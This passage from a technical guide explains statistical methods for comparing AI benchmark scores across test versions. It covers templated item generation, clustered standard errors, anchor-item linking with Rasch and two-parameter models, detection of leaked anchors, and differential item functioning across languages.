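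Another approach predicts an item's difficulty from its features. *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank* gives the general formula, which adds up a weight for each feature and includes a residual for difficulty the features don't explain. With invented weights, an arithmetic item might start at −2 logits and gain 0.5 for each step and 0.3 for each extra digit. An item with three steps and two extra digits would have a difficulty of −2 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 logits. The version without a residual is called the linear logistic test model. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* applied both versions to a program that writes number series.

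Sommer and Arendasy report correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 between predicted and measured difficulty for generators based on a theory of how people solve the items. The item features therefore explain roughly half to four fifths of the variation in difficulty. In simulations, predicted difficulties worked about as well as measured ones once the features explained at least 80% of the variation, so most of these generators fall a bit short. Experts' judgments of difficulty are less accurate, with correlations from 0.80 down to 0.10 or less.

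Weights from human test takers may not carry over to AI models, so the tester should re-estimate them from models' results. They may not carry over between languages either. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that the relative difficulty of their templates varied between languages, with a standard deviation of 0.92 logits.

### The error bar for templated items

Suppose a tester draws 10 instances from each of 100 templates, and a model gets 70% of the 1,000 items right. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. The formula assumes that the items are independent, but a model that solves one instance of a template will probably solve the others too.

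The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the results within a template are. It is the share of the variation in item results that comes from differences between templates. It ranges from 0, where results on two instances of one template are no more alike than results on any other two items, to 1, where a model gets either all of a template's instances right or none. The calculation below uses a value of 0.5.

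1. The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.
2. The effective sample is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182 unrelated items.
3. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 182) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 63% to 77%, rather than from 67% to 73%. Adding more instances hardly narrows it, as the table shows for the same model and intraclass correlation.

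| Templates | Instances of each | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.3 points |

An intraclass correlation of 0.5 is realistic for problems like these. Enevoldsen and colleagues used 100 templates with 20 instances each, and differences between templates accounted for 93% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. They calculate that halving their standard error of 2.3 points would take about 400 templates. Their generator varies names, numbers and surface details. They expect that extra instances would be more useful if it also varied the structure of the problems.

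Instead of using the formula, a tester can use a bootstrap, which means drawing templates at random with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this a few thousand times. The tester needs to draw whole templates with all their instances. Długosz and colleagues resampled 2,000 times for each combination of model and prompt.

The standard error of 3.4 points applies to a claim about school arithmetic in general. For a claim about these 100 templates only, it falls to 1.0 point, which is also the spread a tester will see after rerunning the generator with new seeds. A tester who tried 20 seeds and reported that spread as the standard error for school arithmetic would understate it by a factor of more than three.

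### Using the same templates for both models

If two models each score 70% on separate groups of 100 templates, and each score has a standard error of 3.4 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 3.4²), or 4.8 points. It is much smaller if both models are tested on the same templates, just as it is when they share a set of items.

The variance of one score is 11.55 squared percentage points, of which 10.5 comes from the choice of templates and 1.05 from the choice of instances. If two models are tested on the same templates, and their success rates across templates have a correlation of 0.8, the templates contribute 2 × 10.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 4.2 to the variance of the difference between their scores. The instances contribute 2 × 1.05 = 2.1 if each model gets its own. The total is 6.3, which gives a standard error of √6.3 ≈ 2.5 points. With separate templates for each model, the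 tester would need almost four times as many templates per model to get the same standard error.

A tester can use one seed for last year's model and another for this year's, so the two models don't need to be tested on the same items. The shared templates still remove most of the chance variation, much as anchor items would. The benefit depends on how similar the models are. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

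The results of Enevoldsen and colleagues fit this. With only 10 templates, the standard error of a single score was 7.3 points, but the ranking of the models still correlated at 0.96 with the ranking on all 100. The models differed widely in size, which makes them easier to rank, so 10 templates may not be enough to rank two models with similar scores.

### Controls, and how they fail

The most direct way to keep sets equally difficult is to hold the features that drive difficulty constant across sets. One such feature is the number of clauses in a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote versions with one clause fewer, one more and two more, and accuracy fell by a larger amount with each added clause. But a feature's effect can depend on the testing conditions. When Długosz and colleagues had models write code instead of calculating in text, large numbers no longer had a significant effect.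 If a tester gives this year's models a code tool, number ranges that used to matter a lot may now have almost no effect.

Stratified sampling fixes how many items of each kind go into a set. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* divided its tasks into 12 combinations of structure and size and put 120 tasks from each into every set. Suppose half of a generator's items are easy ones that a model solves 90% of the time, and half are hard ones that it solves 50% of the time. In a random set of 100, the number of easy items has a standard deviation of 5, which alone gives the score a standard deviation of 2 points. Taking exactly 50 of each removes that variation. However, stratifying can only balance the features that the tester recorded, which may not include carrying.

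Pilot runs can reveal the others. Enevoldsen and colleagues generated 20 instances of each problem, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on them and reviewed every template it got wrong. One problem asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, and the answer could be a ratio or a difference in percentage points. A pilot misses a fault if the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. It can also expose the templates to the company that runs the model.

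After a pilot, it is safer to reject instances by a rule about their content, such as a limit on the number of digits, than to delete those that look unusually hard. Exam developers routinely delete such items, and Sommer and Arendasy put the usual loss at 10% to 30%. With few pilot models, though, many of the outliers will be due to chance. Worse, if model A was in the pilot and the tester deletes items that A failed, A's score goes up and its rivals' scores may not. If the tester does delete instances based on pilot results, it is safer to use pilot models that are not part of the comparison.

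The rejection rule also changes what the test measures. In one version of their test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant statement to each problem, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new attempt in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote such statements and GPT-5.5 rejected any that a sensible reader might use in the calculation. On the unscreened problems, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. On the 117 of 945 that passed, three models lost between 0 and 2 points, no more than would be expected by chance. A second AI screener kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed about individual problems, so changing the screener between sets in effect changes the generator.

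Keeping the seed secret stops developers from training on the exact items. If the program is public, the seed should be a long random number, because anyone can try obvious choices such as the test date. After the test, the tester can publish the seed so that others can reproduce the set.

Even if the seed is secret, a developer who has the template's program, or enough of its past output, can train a model on thousands of other instances, and the model may learn the solution without seeing the test items. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own templates. Sommer and Arendasy point out that a leaked template compromises every item it can produce, and research on people supports the concern. People who retake an ability test usually gain about 0.4 standard deviations if the items are identical and about 0.2 if they are new. But if the new items differ only on the surface,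 the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones.

The best check is to hold back some templates, or write new ones, and compare the models on both groups. Suppose model B leads an older model A by 12 points on 100 old templates and by 4 points on 100 new ones. If each lead has a standard error of 2.5 points, the 8-point difference between the leads has a standard error of 3.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. B may well have learned the old templates, and the 4-point lead is the one to report.

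## Linking two sets through shared items

Human writers and benchmark maintainers can't control difficulty as closely as a program with templates can, but they can measure it afterwards if they keep some of the same items in each set. They can use these shared items, called anchor items, to tell whether scores changed because of the models or because of the questions.

The arithmetic is short. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the anchors and deciding which numbers to estimate again.

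### Choosing the anchors

Anchors work best when their makeup matches that of the whole set. Suppose a set is 40% programming and 60% mathematics, and the latest models have gained 1 logit in programming but only 0.2 in mathematics. Their average gain is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 logits. If every anchor is a programming task, the estimated gain will be 1 logit, and the new set will look about half a logit harder than it is.

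The anchors also need to vary in difficulty. An item that every model passes has no usable difficulty estimate, because the results fit any very low value about equally well. Estimates are also imprecise for items that nearly every model passes or fails. If n models of similar ability each answer an item once with probability p of success, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). With 12 models, that is 0.58 logits when p is 50% and 1.3 logits when p is 95%. Next year's models will probably be stronger, so it makes sense to include some anchors that most current models fail.

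*The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews exam developers' rules of thumb for how many anchors to use. One is to keep 20 items or 20% of the set, whichever is more. In a 1988 comparison by Hills and colleagues, 10 anchors were enough alongside 45 unshared items, but five were not. In simulations, Weber and colleagues found that more anchors and longer sets both improved the estimates, with diminishing returns. They also found that a longer set could partly make up for a smaller share of anchors.

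The link compares the anchors' average difficulty in two calibrations, so its standard error is roughly the error for one item times √2, divided by the square root of the number of anchors. For items of middling difficulty:

| Test takers per set | Anchors | Standard error of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 500 students | 10 | 0.04 logits |
| 12 models | 20 | 0.18 logits |
| 12 models | 50 | 0.12 logits |

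An error of 0.18 logits can shift a score by up to 4.5 percentage points, so a tester with few models needs more shared items than an exam board does. The figures for models also understate the error, because related models tend to fail the same items.

Running each model several times helps in estimating item difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for most of their benchmarks from only 12 models, with up to 32 answers per item from each. They ranked the available models using a public leaderboard, divided the ranking into intervals, chose one model from each, and added a few from the top and bottom. The difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. But repeated answers from the same models can't show how another model with different weaknesses would have done.

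Weber and colleagues found that anchors with high *discrimination*, meaning that the chance of success rises sharply with ability, strongly improved the link, and that guessing weakened it. For an AI test, this favours anchors that require a written answer over multiple-choice questions with four options.

The tester should keep the anchors secret and make sure nothing distinguishes them from the other items. The tester can also replace the anchors in rotation, so that the first and second sets share one group, the second and third share another, and no anchor appears in more than two sets. This limits the damage if some anchors leak.

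Relying on one anchor is risky even if it never leaks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares how people and AI models rate online comments on questions such as how disrespectful or dehumanizing they are. It puts the two sets of question difficulties on one scale by shifting all the human difficulties by the amount that makes a single question match. Most questions came in the same order on both scales, but the hate speech question ranked lower on the AI scale and the dehumanization question ranked higher. If either of those two had been the anchor, the human difficulties would probably have shifted by a different amount. Averaging over many anchors reduces the effect of such disagreements.

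### A worked example with five anchors

Suppose a tester has kept five anchors, which is too few in practice but keeps the example simple. The tester calibrated them with last year's models, then again with this year's models as part of the new set.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New estimate | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
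| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

All five items look 0.4 logits easier, although nobody has changed them. Calibration software often puts the scale's arbitrary zero point at the average ability of the models in the data. This year's models are 0.4 logits better on average, so the same items lie 0.4 logits lower relative to that average.

The link then takes four steps:

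1. Calibrate the new set by itself, with the anchors and the new items together. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide to a program for Rasch analysis, recommends analysing each test separately first, because two tests that make no sense apart will make none together.
2. Subtract the anchors' average new difficulty from their average old difficulty: 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4.
3. Add 0.4 to every ability on the new scale. A model at 1.0 on the new scale stands at 1.4 on the old one.
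4. Add 0.4 to the difficulty of every new item as well. An item at 0.9 on the new scale has a difficulty of 1.3 on the old one, and can serve as an anchor in a later set.

Most readers will want a score rather than an ability, so the tester adds up the model's chance of success on each item of the old set. Suppose the old set has 100 items, 20 at each of the anchors' difficulties.

| Difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Expected correct out of 20 |
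|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 18.3 |
| −0.2 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 78.6% | 15.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 69.0% | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 47.5% | 9.5 |

The expected score is about 74%. A tester who forgot the link and used an ability of 1.0 would have projected 67%.

Real anchors rarely agree this closely. Suppose the five differences were 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is still 0.4, but their standard deviation is 0.22, so the standard error of the shift is 0.22/√5 = 0.1 logits. With so few anchors, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about 0.12 to 0.68, and the projected score could be between 69% and 78%. Twenty anchors with the same scatter would narrow the score range to between 72% and 76%. Neither range includes the error in the model's ability estimate.

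If the tester rotates the anchors, the shifts add up. For example, shifts of 0.4 from the second set to the first and 0.3 from the third to the second give a shift of 0.7 from the third to the first. The errors also accumulate, so if each shift has a standard error of 0.1, their sum has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

### When the two scales have different units

The example needed only a shift because one logit meant the same on both scales. Many testers use a *two-parameter model*, which adds a discrimination value, a, for each item:

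P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Software for this model often sets the average ability in each group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If this year's models are closer together than last year's, one unit on the new scale is a smaller step in ability than one unit on the old scale. The conversion then has to rescale as well as shift:

- old ability = A × new ability + B
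- old difficulty = A × new difficulty + B
- old discrimination = new discrimination / A

The gap between ability and difficulty changes by a factor of A, and dividing the discrimination by A cancels this out, so the predicted chance of success stays the same.

The simplest way to find A and B is the *mean-sigma method*, which matches the average and the spread of the anchors' difficulties:

- A = standard deviation of old difficulties / standard deviation of new difficulties
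- B = average old difficulty − A × average new difficulty

In the example, both standard deviations are 0.93, so A is 1 and B is 0.4. If the new difficulties had the same average but a standard deviation of 1.24, A would be 0.75 and B would be 0.2 − 0.75 × (−0.2) = 0.35. The model at 1.0 would then convert to 1.10.

Mean-sigma is sensitive to a few extreme items. In the simulated exam data that Briggs uses, 500 students took each form, and the forms shared 10 anchors. The second group's true mean was 0.5 above the first's, and its standard deviation was 0.8, so the correct values were A = 0.8 and B = 0.5. Mean-sigma gave an A of only 0.51. One cause was the easiest anchor, whose estimated difficulty was −0.9 in the first calibration and −3.3 in the second. Its estimated discrimination had also halved, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. An average student in the second group would have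 a 74% chance of success on that anchor under the first estimates and 77% under the second. But mean-sigma ignores discrimination, so the extreme difficulty lowered A.

*Characteristic-curve methods* avoid this by comparing chances of success. An item's characteristic curve shows the chance of success at each level of ability. A computer tries different values of A and B until the anchors' curves from the new calibration, once converted, lie as close as possible to the old ones. There are two common ways to measure the distance:

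- **Haebara:** at each ability level, take the difference between the old and converted curves for each anchor, square it, and add up the squares.
- **Stocking-Lord:** at each ability level, add up the curves of all the anchors first, then take the difference between the two totals and square it.

Suppose that at some ability level, the old curves give a 60% chance of success on each of two anchors, and the converted curves give 65% and 55%. The Haebara method counts two errors of five percentage points, while the Stocking-Lord method counts none because the expected number of correct answers is the same.

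The table below shows how the methods did on Briggs's data. Two of them don't use A and B, and the next part explains those. The last column shows where a student two standard deviations above the second group's average would fall on the first group's scale.

| Method | Average of second group | Standard deviation | Student two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.10 |
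| Mean-sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Mean-mean (A from average discriminations) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 2.01 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.92 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.94 |

All the methods place the average student within 0.1 of the truth, but mean-sigma is off by 0.6 for the strong student. An error in A has the largest effect far from the average, where the best new AI models tend to be. Mean-mean's good result may be luck, since this is a single simulated data set. Briggs cites a standard textbook that favors the characteristic-curve methods because they are more stable from one sample to the next. Weber and colleagues found that the choice of method made little difference to how well they recovered the true values.

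The same formulas work for sets that share models instead of items, with the models' abilities replacing the anchors' difficulties. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach to combine subsets of large benchmarks.

Whether to estimate A depends on the data. On some AI tests, the gaps between models' scores widen from one version to the next. Costa compared the two versions of METR's time-horizon test and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a model with twice another's time horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. But a slope estimated from so few models is imprecise. A tester with a dozen AI models is probably better off using the Rasch model, which fixes A at 1, and checking whether hard and easy anchors shift by the same amount.

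The Rasch model can predict answers fairly well despite its simplicity. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) fit a single Rasch model to all the benchmarks, with one ability per AI model. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out answer, the Rasch model rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 83% of the time.

### Separate, concurrent and fixed-parameter calibration

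In the worked example, the tester calibrated each set separately and then computed the link. This leaves everything on the old scale untouched, so published scores stay the same. It also gives two difficulty estimates for every anchor, which the tester can compare to find anchors that have changed.

*Concurrent calibration* analyzes the results from both sets together. Last year's models have no results on the new items, and this year's have none on the retired items, but the software can treat these as missing. Because both sets contain the anchors, the analysis places all the items and models on one scale without a separate linking step. It uses all the evidence at once, but it also re-estimates the old items. In Briggs's data, one anchor's difficulty moved from 0.35 to 0.58 when the second group's results were added, while the items that only the first group had taken hardly moved. On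 a leaderboard, a model's score could rise or fall slightly each time the maintainers added a new set, even if nobody had rerun the model.

*Fixed-parameter calibration* avoids this by holding the anchors at their old values while the software estimates the new items and the new models' abilities. The results are already on the old scale, so published scores don't change. However, any error in an anchor's old difficulty stays in the scale permanently. The tester also has to let the software estimate the average and spread of the new models' abilities. Leaving these at the usual 0 and 1 amounts to assuming that this year's models are no better than last year's.

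| Calibration | What it estimates | Do published scores move? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, then linked | The new set, then the conversion | No | The conversion adds its own error |
| Concurrent | Every item and model, old and new | Yes, usually slightly | Old results change with each update |
| Fixed-parameter | New items and new models only | No | Errors in old anchor values persist |

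A tester can also calibrate all the items concurrently once and then keep the resulting scale fixed. *Equitable Test Equating* describes how the University of Chicago Center for School Improvement did this with 36 overlapping mathematics tests for pupils in grades 1 to 8. One analysis put 3,000 items and 12,000 pupils on a single scale, and the center then applied that scale to two million test records from eight years. Any new test that includes items from a calibrated bank is automatically on the same scale. For AI, this method suits a benchmark that begins with a large pool of items and releases them gradually.

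### Fixed-parameter calibration on AI benchmarks

The largest test of these ideas on AI results comes from Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026). They wanted to add datasets to a collection of benchmarks without rerunning every earlier model. One collection had 395 models and the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, which they treated as separate datasets. They added the datasets one at a time in random order:

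1. They fitted a two-parameter model to the first dataset, using results from a group of reference models. Their version describes each model's ability with several numbers instead of one.
2. They grouped items with similar parameters into clusters and kept the most representative item of each cluster as an anchor.
3. They added the next dataset and estimated its items while holding the existing anchors fixed, then chose anchors from the new dataset too.
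4. For each test model, they used only its answers to the accumulated anchors to estimate its ability, and predicted its score on the whole of the newly added dataset.

With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed about the same as the chain of datasets grew. A hundred anchors is about 7% of GSM8K and 1% of HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

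Habba and colleagues compared this with concurrent calibration and with averaging a model's results on the same number of randomly chosen items. The figures below are rank correlations between the models' predicted order and their order on the full datasets, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Method | Leaderboard, 25 anchors | Leaderboard, 100 | Leaderboard, 200 | MMLU, 10 anchors | MMLU, 50 | MMLU, 100 |
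|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Concurrent | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fixed-parameter | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Holding the anchors fixed worked almost as well as re-estimating everything. The advantage over random items was clear with few anchors but small with 100 or more, and on MMLU with 50 anchors, random items did slightly better. A tester who can run a few hundred items may therefore not need item response theory to rank models on a single dataset. Its main benefit here is putting models tested at different times on one scale.

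The choice of anchors mattered more than the calibration method. When Habba and colleagues replaced the clusters with the most discriminating items, prediction error rose substantially. Those items lay in a narrow region, while the clusters covered the full range of difficulty and discrimination, so the result need not contradict Weber and colleagues' finding that highly discriminating items make better anchors. High discrimination is therefore useful for choosing between two otherwise similar items, but not as the only criterion.

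*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a similar clustering method, which follows the earlier tinyBenchmarks method. It groups items into 100 clusters by which models got them right, then keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster as an anchor. Each anchor's weight is its cluster's share of all the items, so an anchor whose cluster holds 5% of the items counts for 5% of the estimated score.

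Habba and colleagues also varied the number of reference models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the results were unstable with 25 and became reliable at around 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because its subjects all use the same multiple-choice format. They conclude that accurate predictions need at least dozens of reference models, which seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' 12. The numbers probably differ because Sun and colleagues estimated one difficulty per item and had many answers from each model, while Habba and colleagues estimated several parameters per item. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which uses nine reference models, likewise cautions that more complex statistical models can be fitted to only those nine.

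*Growing Pains* used only existing datasets. It shows that anchors can link a growing collection of benchmarks, but not that the method works for questions newly written by an AI model, which is a harder problem.

### Sixty-nine methods on a thousand exams

Exam researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute a link, and they usually demonstrate each new one on one or two data sets. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 of them on 1,000 real exams from Cambridge's examination boards.

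Each exam had at least 5,000 candidates. Benton and Carroll split its questions into two shorter forms with some shared anchors, and used all the candidates to work out the true conversion between the forms. They then drew a small sample of candidates for each form, applied every method, and measured how far each conversion was from the true one. They did this in 60 scenarios, varying the sample size from 50 to 2,000 candidates per form, the share of anchors in each form from 18% to 40%, and the difference in ability between the two groups from none to about 0.8 standard deviations.

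The table shows the most accurate method when anchors made up 25% of each form, and that method's average error as a percentage of full marks.

| Candidates per form | Groups of equal ability | Medium difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Odds-transform, 2.08 | Odds-transform, 2.55 | Rasch, 2.86 |
| 100 | Odds-transform, 1.65 | Rasch, 2.07 | Rasch, 2.47 |
| 500 | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.87 | Varying discrimination, 1.18 | Varying discrimination, 1.73 |
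| 2,000 | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.44 | Varying discrimination, 0.81 | Varying discrimination, 1.40 |

- *Odds-transform equating* is a new method from the same study. It is a single formula for converting scores that matches zero to zero, full marks to full marks and the average to the average.
- The Rasch entries use a version of the model for questions worth several marks, with concurrent calibration.
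- *Equipercentile equating* treats two scores as equal if the same share of candidates got that score or less. Smoothing removes accidental bumps in the distributions.
- "Varying discrimination" stands for a version of the two-parameter model for questions worth several marks, also with concurrent calibration.

With few candidates, simple methods did best because they have less to estimate. The models with varying discrimination sometimes gave very inaccurate results with 50 or 100 candidates, probably because the software failed to converge. With 500 or more, they could use the extra detail. But the leading methods often differed by 0.1 percentage points or less, and Benton and Carroll suggest the Rasch model as a good default.

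It was easier to say which methods to avoid, because for 47 of the methods, a particular alternative did better in all 60 scenarios. Making no adjustment was the clearest case. It did worse than 38 other methods every time. Separate calibration of the Rasch model, with either Stocking-Lord or Haebara, always did slightly worse than concurrent calibration. For the models with varying discrimination, Stocking-Lord did better than Haebara. Benton and Carroll warn that some of these small differences may come from software settings.

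They also found that a method's sensitivity to conditions can matter more than its best result. With 2,000 candidates and the fewest anchors, unsmoothed equipercentile equating had a typical error of 0.5% when the groups were equally able and 6.5% when they differed greatly in ability. For the Rasch model, different conditions often changed the error by a percentage point or less.

### What carries over to AI models

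The Cambridge scenarios with a large difference in ability are the most relevant for AI, because the models that take a new set are usually stronger than those that took the old one. In those scenarios, many methods that don't use item response theory systematically adjusted too little for the difference between the groups, which made the stronger group's form look easier than it was. In an AI evaluation, this bias would attribute part of the models' improvement to easier questions and understate progress. The Rasch model and its relatives showed much less of it, which is a good reason to use them for measuring a trend even when a simpler method is good enough for a ranking.

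The preference for simple methods in small samples should carry over to AI evaluations too, probably even more strongly, because many of them have fewer models than the 50 candidates per form in the smallest Cambridge samples. Weber and colleagues found that samples below 100 gave inadequate estimates, but they tested only item response models that let discrimination vary, some of which also estimated guessing. Their result is therefore a reason to avoid those models with a dozen AI systems, but it doesn't show that linking itself would fail.

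The Cambridge results may overstate how well linking would work for AI benchmarks, because both forms were random halves of the same exam and so covered the same material in the same style. If a benchmark's maintainers bring in new writers or a new generator, they may also change what the test measures, and even the best method can correct only for the change in difficulty.

The exams were also short, averaging fewer than 20 questions per form, and none were purely multiple-choice. AI benchmarks often have thousands of items, and Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimation methods can become too slow or demanding at that size. Fixed-parameter calibration reduces this problem because each update uses only the anchors and the new items. Benton and Carroll did not include it in their comparison, so the evidence that it performs about as well as concurrent calibration comes mainly from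 *Growing Pains*.

A safety threshold needs the link to be accurate near one score, so the average error can be misleading. Benton and Carroll found that straight-line conversions did worse at scores of 20% and 80% of full marks than they did overall. Equipercentile methods also did worse there in small samples, especially at the 20% mark, where there were few candidates. The same problem arises when only one or two models have reached a threshold. Adding anchors near that level of difficulty would help more than adding them in the middle of the scale.

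## Checking whether the link holds

A linking calculation always produces a number, even if a developer has trained on one of the anchors or the panel has too few models to support the estimate. The tester should check the anchors first, because a bad one distorts most of the later checks.

### Anchors that have changed

Anchor drift is a change in an anchor's difficulty that the models' general ability doesn't explain. Suppose the hardest of the five anchors in the earlier example leaked and this year's models trained on it, so it now looks 1.5 logits easier than it should.

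| Anchor | Old difficulty | New estimate | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 (leaked) | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The average shift rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so every new model's score is 0.3 logits too high, even if the model never saw the leaked item. For a model at 50% correct, that is about 7 percentage points. The new items also look 0.3 logits harder than they are, and the error will carry over if they later serve as anchors. The median of the five differences is still 0.4. With 20 anchors, one such leak would move the average by only 0.075 logits.

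A plot of old difficulty against new difficulty shows this kind of problem. Under the Rasch model, sound anchors lie along a straight line with a slope of 1. Here four anchors lie on the line and the fifth is 1.5 logits away. A different slope suggests that the two scales have different units. Two parallel lines suggest that two kinds of item, such as programming and mathematics, have shifted by different amounts.

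A leak does more harm if the tester also estimates the slope. With the mean-sigma method, the leaked anchor shrinks the spread of the new difficulties from 0.93 to 0.58, which gives A = 1.6 and B = 1.0. A new model at −1.0 still converts to the correct −0.6, but a model at 1.0 converts to 2.6 instead of 1.4. In this case, the error falls mostly on the strongest models.

Exam developers automate the removal of outliers. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam. The procedure fits a provisional mean-sigma link, removes the 10% of anchors farthest from it, and refits, for at most five rounds. In the example above, the provisional link has the wrong slope, 1.6, but the leaked anchor is still the farthest from it (1.1 logits, against 0.7 for the next).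 Removing that anchor restores a slope of 1 and a shift of 0.4. The final link uses a version of the Haebara method that gives large discrepancies less influence than squaring would.

Their rule removes anchors even when none has changed, and five rounds could discard about 40% of them. Duolingo has tens of thousands of items and can lose that many, but a tester with 20 anchors probably can't. The median or a fixed limit in logits is safer for a small set. The tester should set the limit before seeing the results, because it is easy to keep removing anchors until the trend looks right.

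With few models, even a large leak can be hard to tell from noise. If 12 models take each set, the difference between two difficulty estimates for an item of medium difficulty has a standard error of about 0.8 logits, so a 1.5-logit change is less than two standard errors. Checking 50 anchors also creates 50 chances of a false alarm, so keeping the overall risk at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors for each anchor. A 1.5-logit change reaches that threshold only with around 40 models per set.

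Checking one new model at a time can help, since a leak may benefit only one developer. Suppose the tester estimates model B's ability from 450 new items and predicts that B will get 35 of the 50 anchors right. If B gets 44, the gap of 9 is more than two and a half times its standard error of about 3.4, so B has probably seen some of the anchors.

The plot can't reveal a change that affects every anchor equally. If all five leaked and each looked 0.5 logits easier, they would still form a perfect line, and the median would be wrong. A new scoring rule can have the same effect. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* compared 22 models on two public leaderboards for MMLU. One leaderboard recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. A model that gives the correct option a 60% probability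 every time would average 60% on the first and 100% on the second. The 22 models tended to get higher ability estimates from the second. Much of the gap in scores disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with whether each model's most probable option was right.

To catch a general change, the tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on the anchors. If the new set appears 0.9 logits harder than the old one based on the anchors but only 0.4 harder based on a frozen reference model, the anchors may have leaked as a group. Rerunning the reference model on the old set is also worthwhile. Its score there should change only by chance, so a clear difference points to the scoring or the test conditions.

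Some anchors are faulty from the start. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 66 models' results on 567 MMLU items. On the 144 items that fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly, a model's result on an item had an average correlation of −0.02 with its score on the rest of the test. Stronger models did no better on these items than weaker ones, so many of the items may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. A link needs some hard anchors, but the tester should first confirm that better models are more likely to solve them.

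### Items that are harder for one family of models

An item shows *differential item functioning* if it is harder for one group of test takers than for another group of the same ability. With AI models, the groups could be families from different developers. Suppose two families have the same overall ability, but 70% of the models in one solve an item and only 40% in the other. The item is then about 1.25 logits harder for the second family. If it serves as an anchor, the link will depend on how many models from each family took each set.

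Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this idea to translated benchmarks. The same models answered every language version, so the comparison is between languages and not between families, but the procedure would be much the same:

1. They fitted a Rasch model to each language version separately. For Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, they also fitted each of six subject areas separately.
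2. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and measured how much each item's rank varied between languages.
3. They used the quarter of items with the steadiest ranks as anchors and linked each language to English. This step removes any general difference in difficulty between the languages.
4. For each remaining item, they calculated how far its difficulty still differed from English and tested whether the difference was significant. They adjusted the tests so that no more than about 5% of the flagged items should be false alarms.

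| | MGSM (school arithmetic) | Global MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages | 11 | 7 |
| Items per language | 250 | 400 |
| Tested items flagged | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

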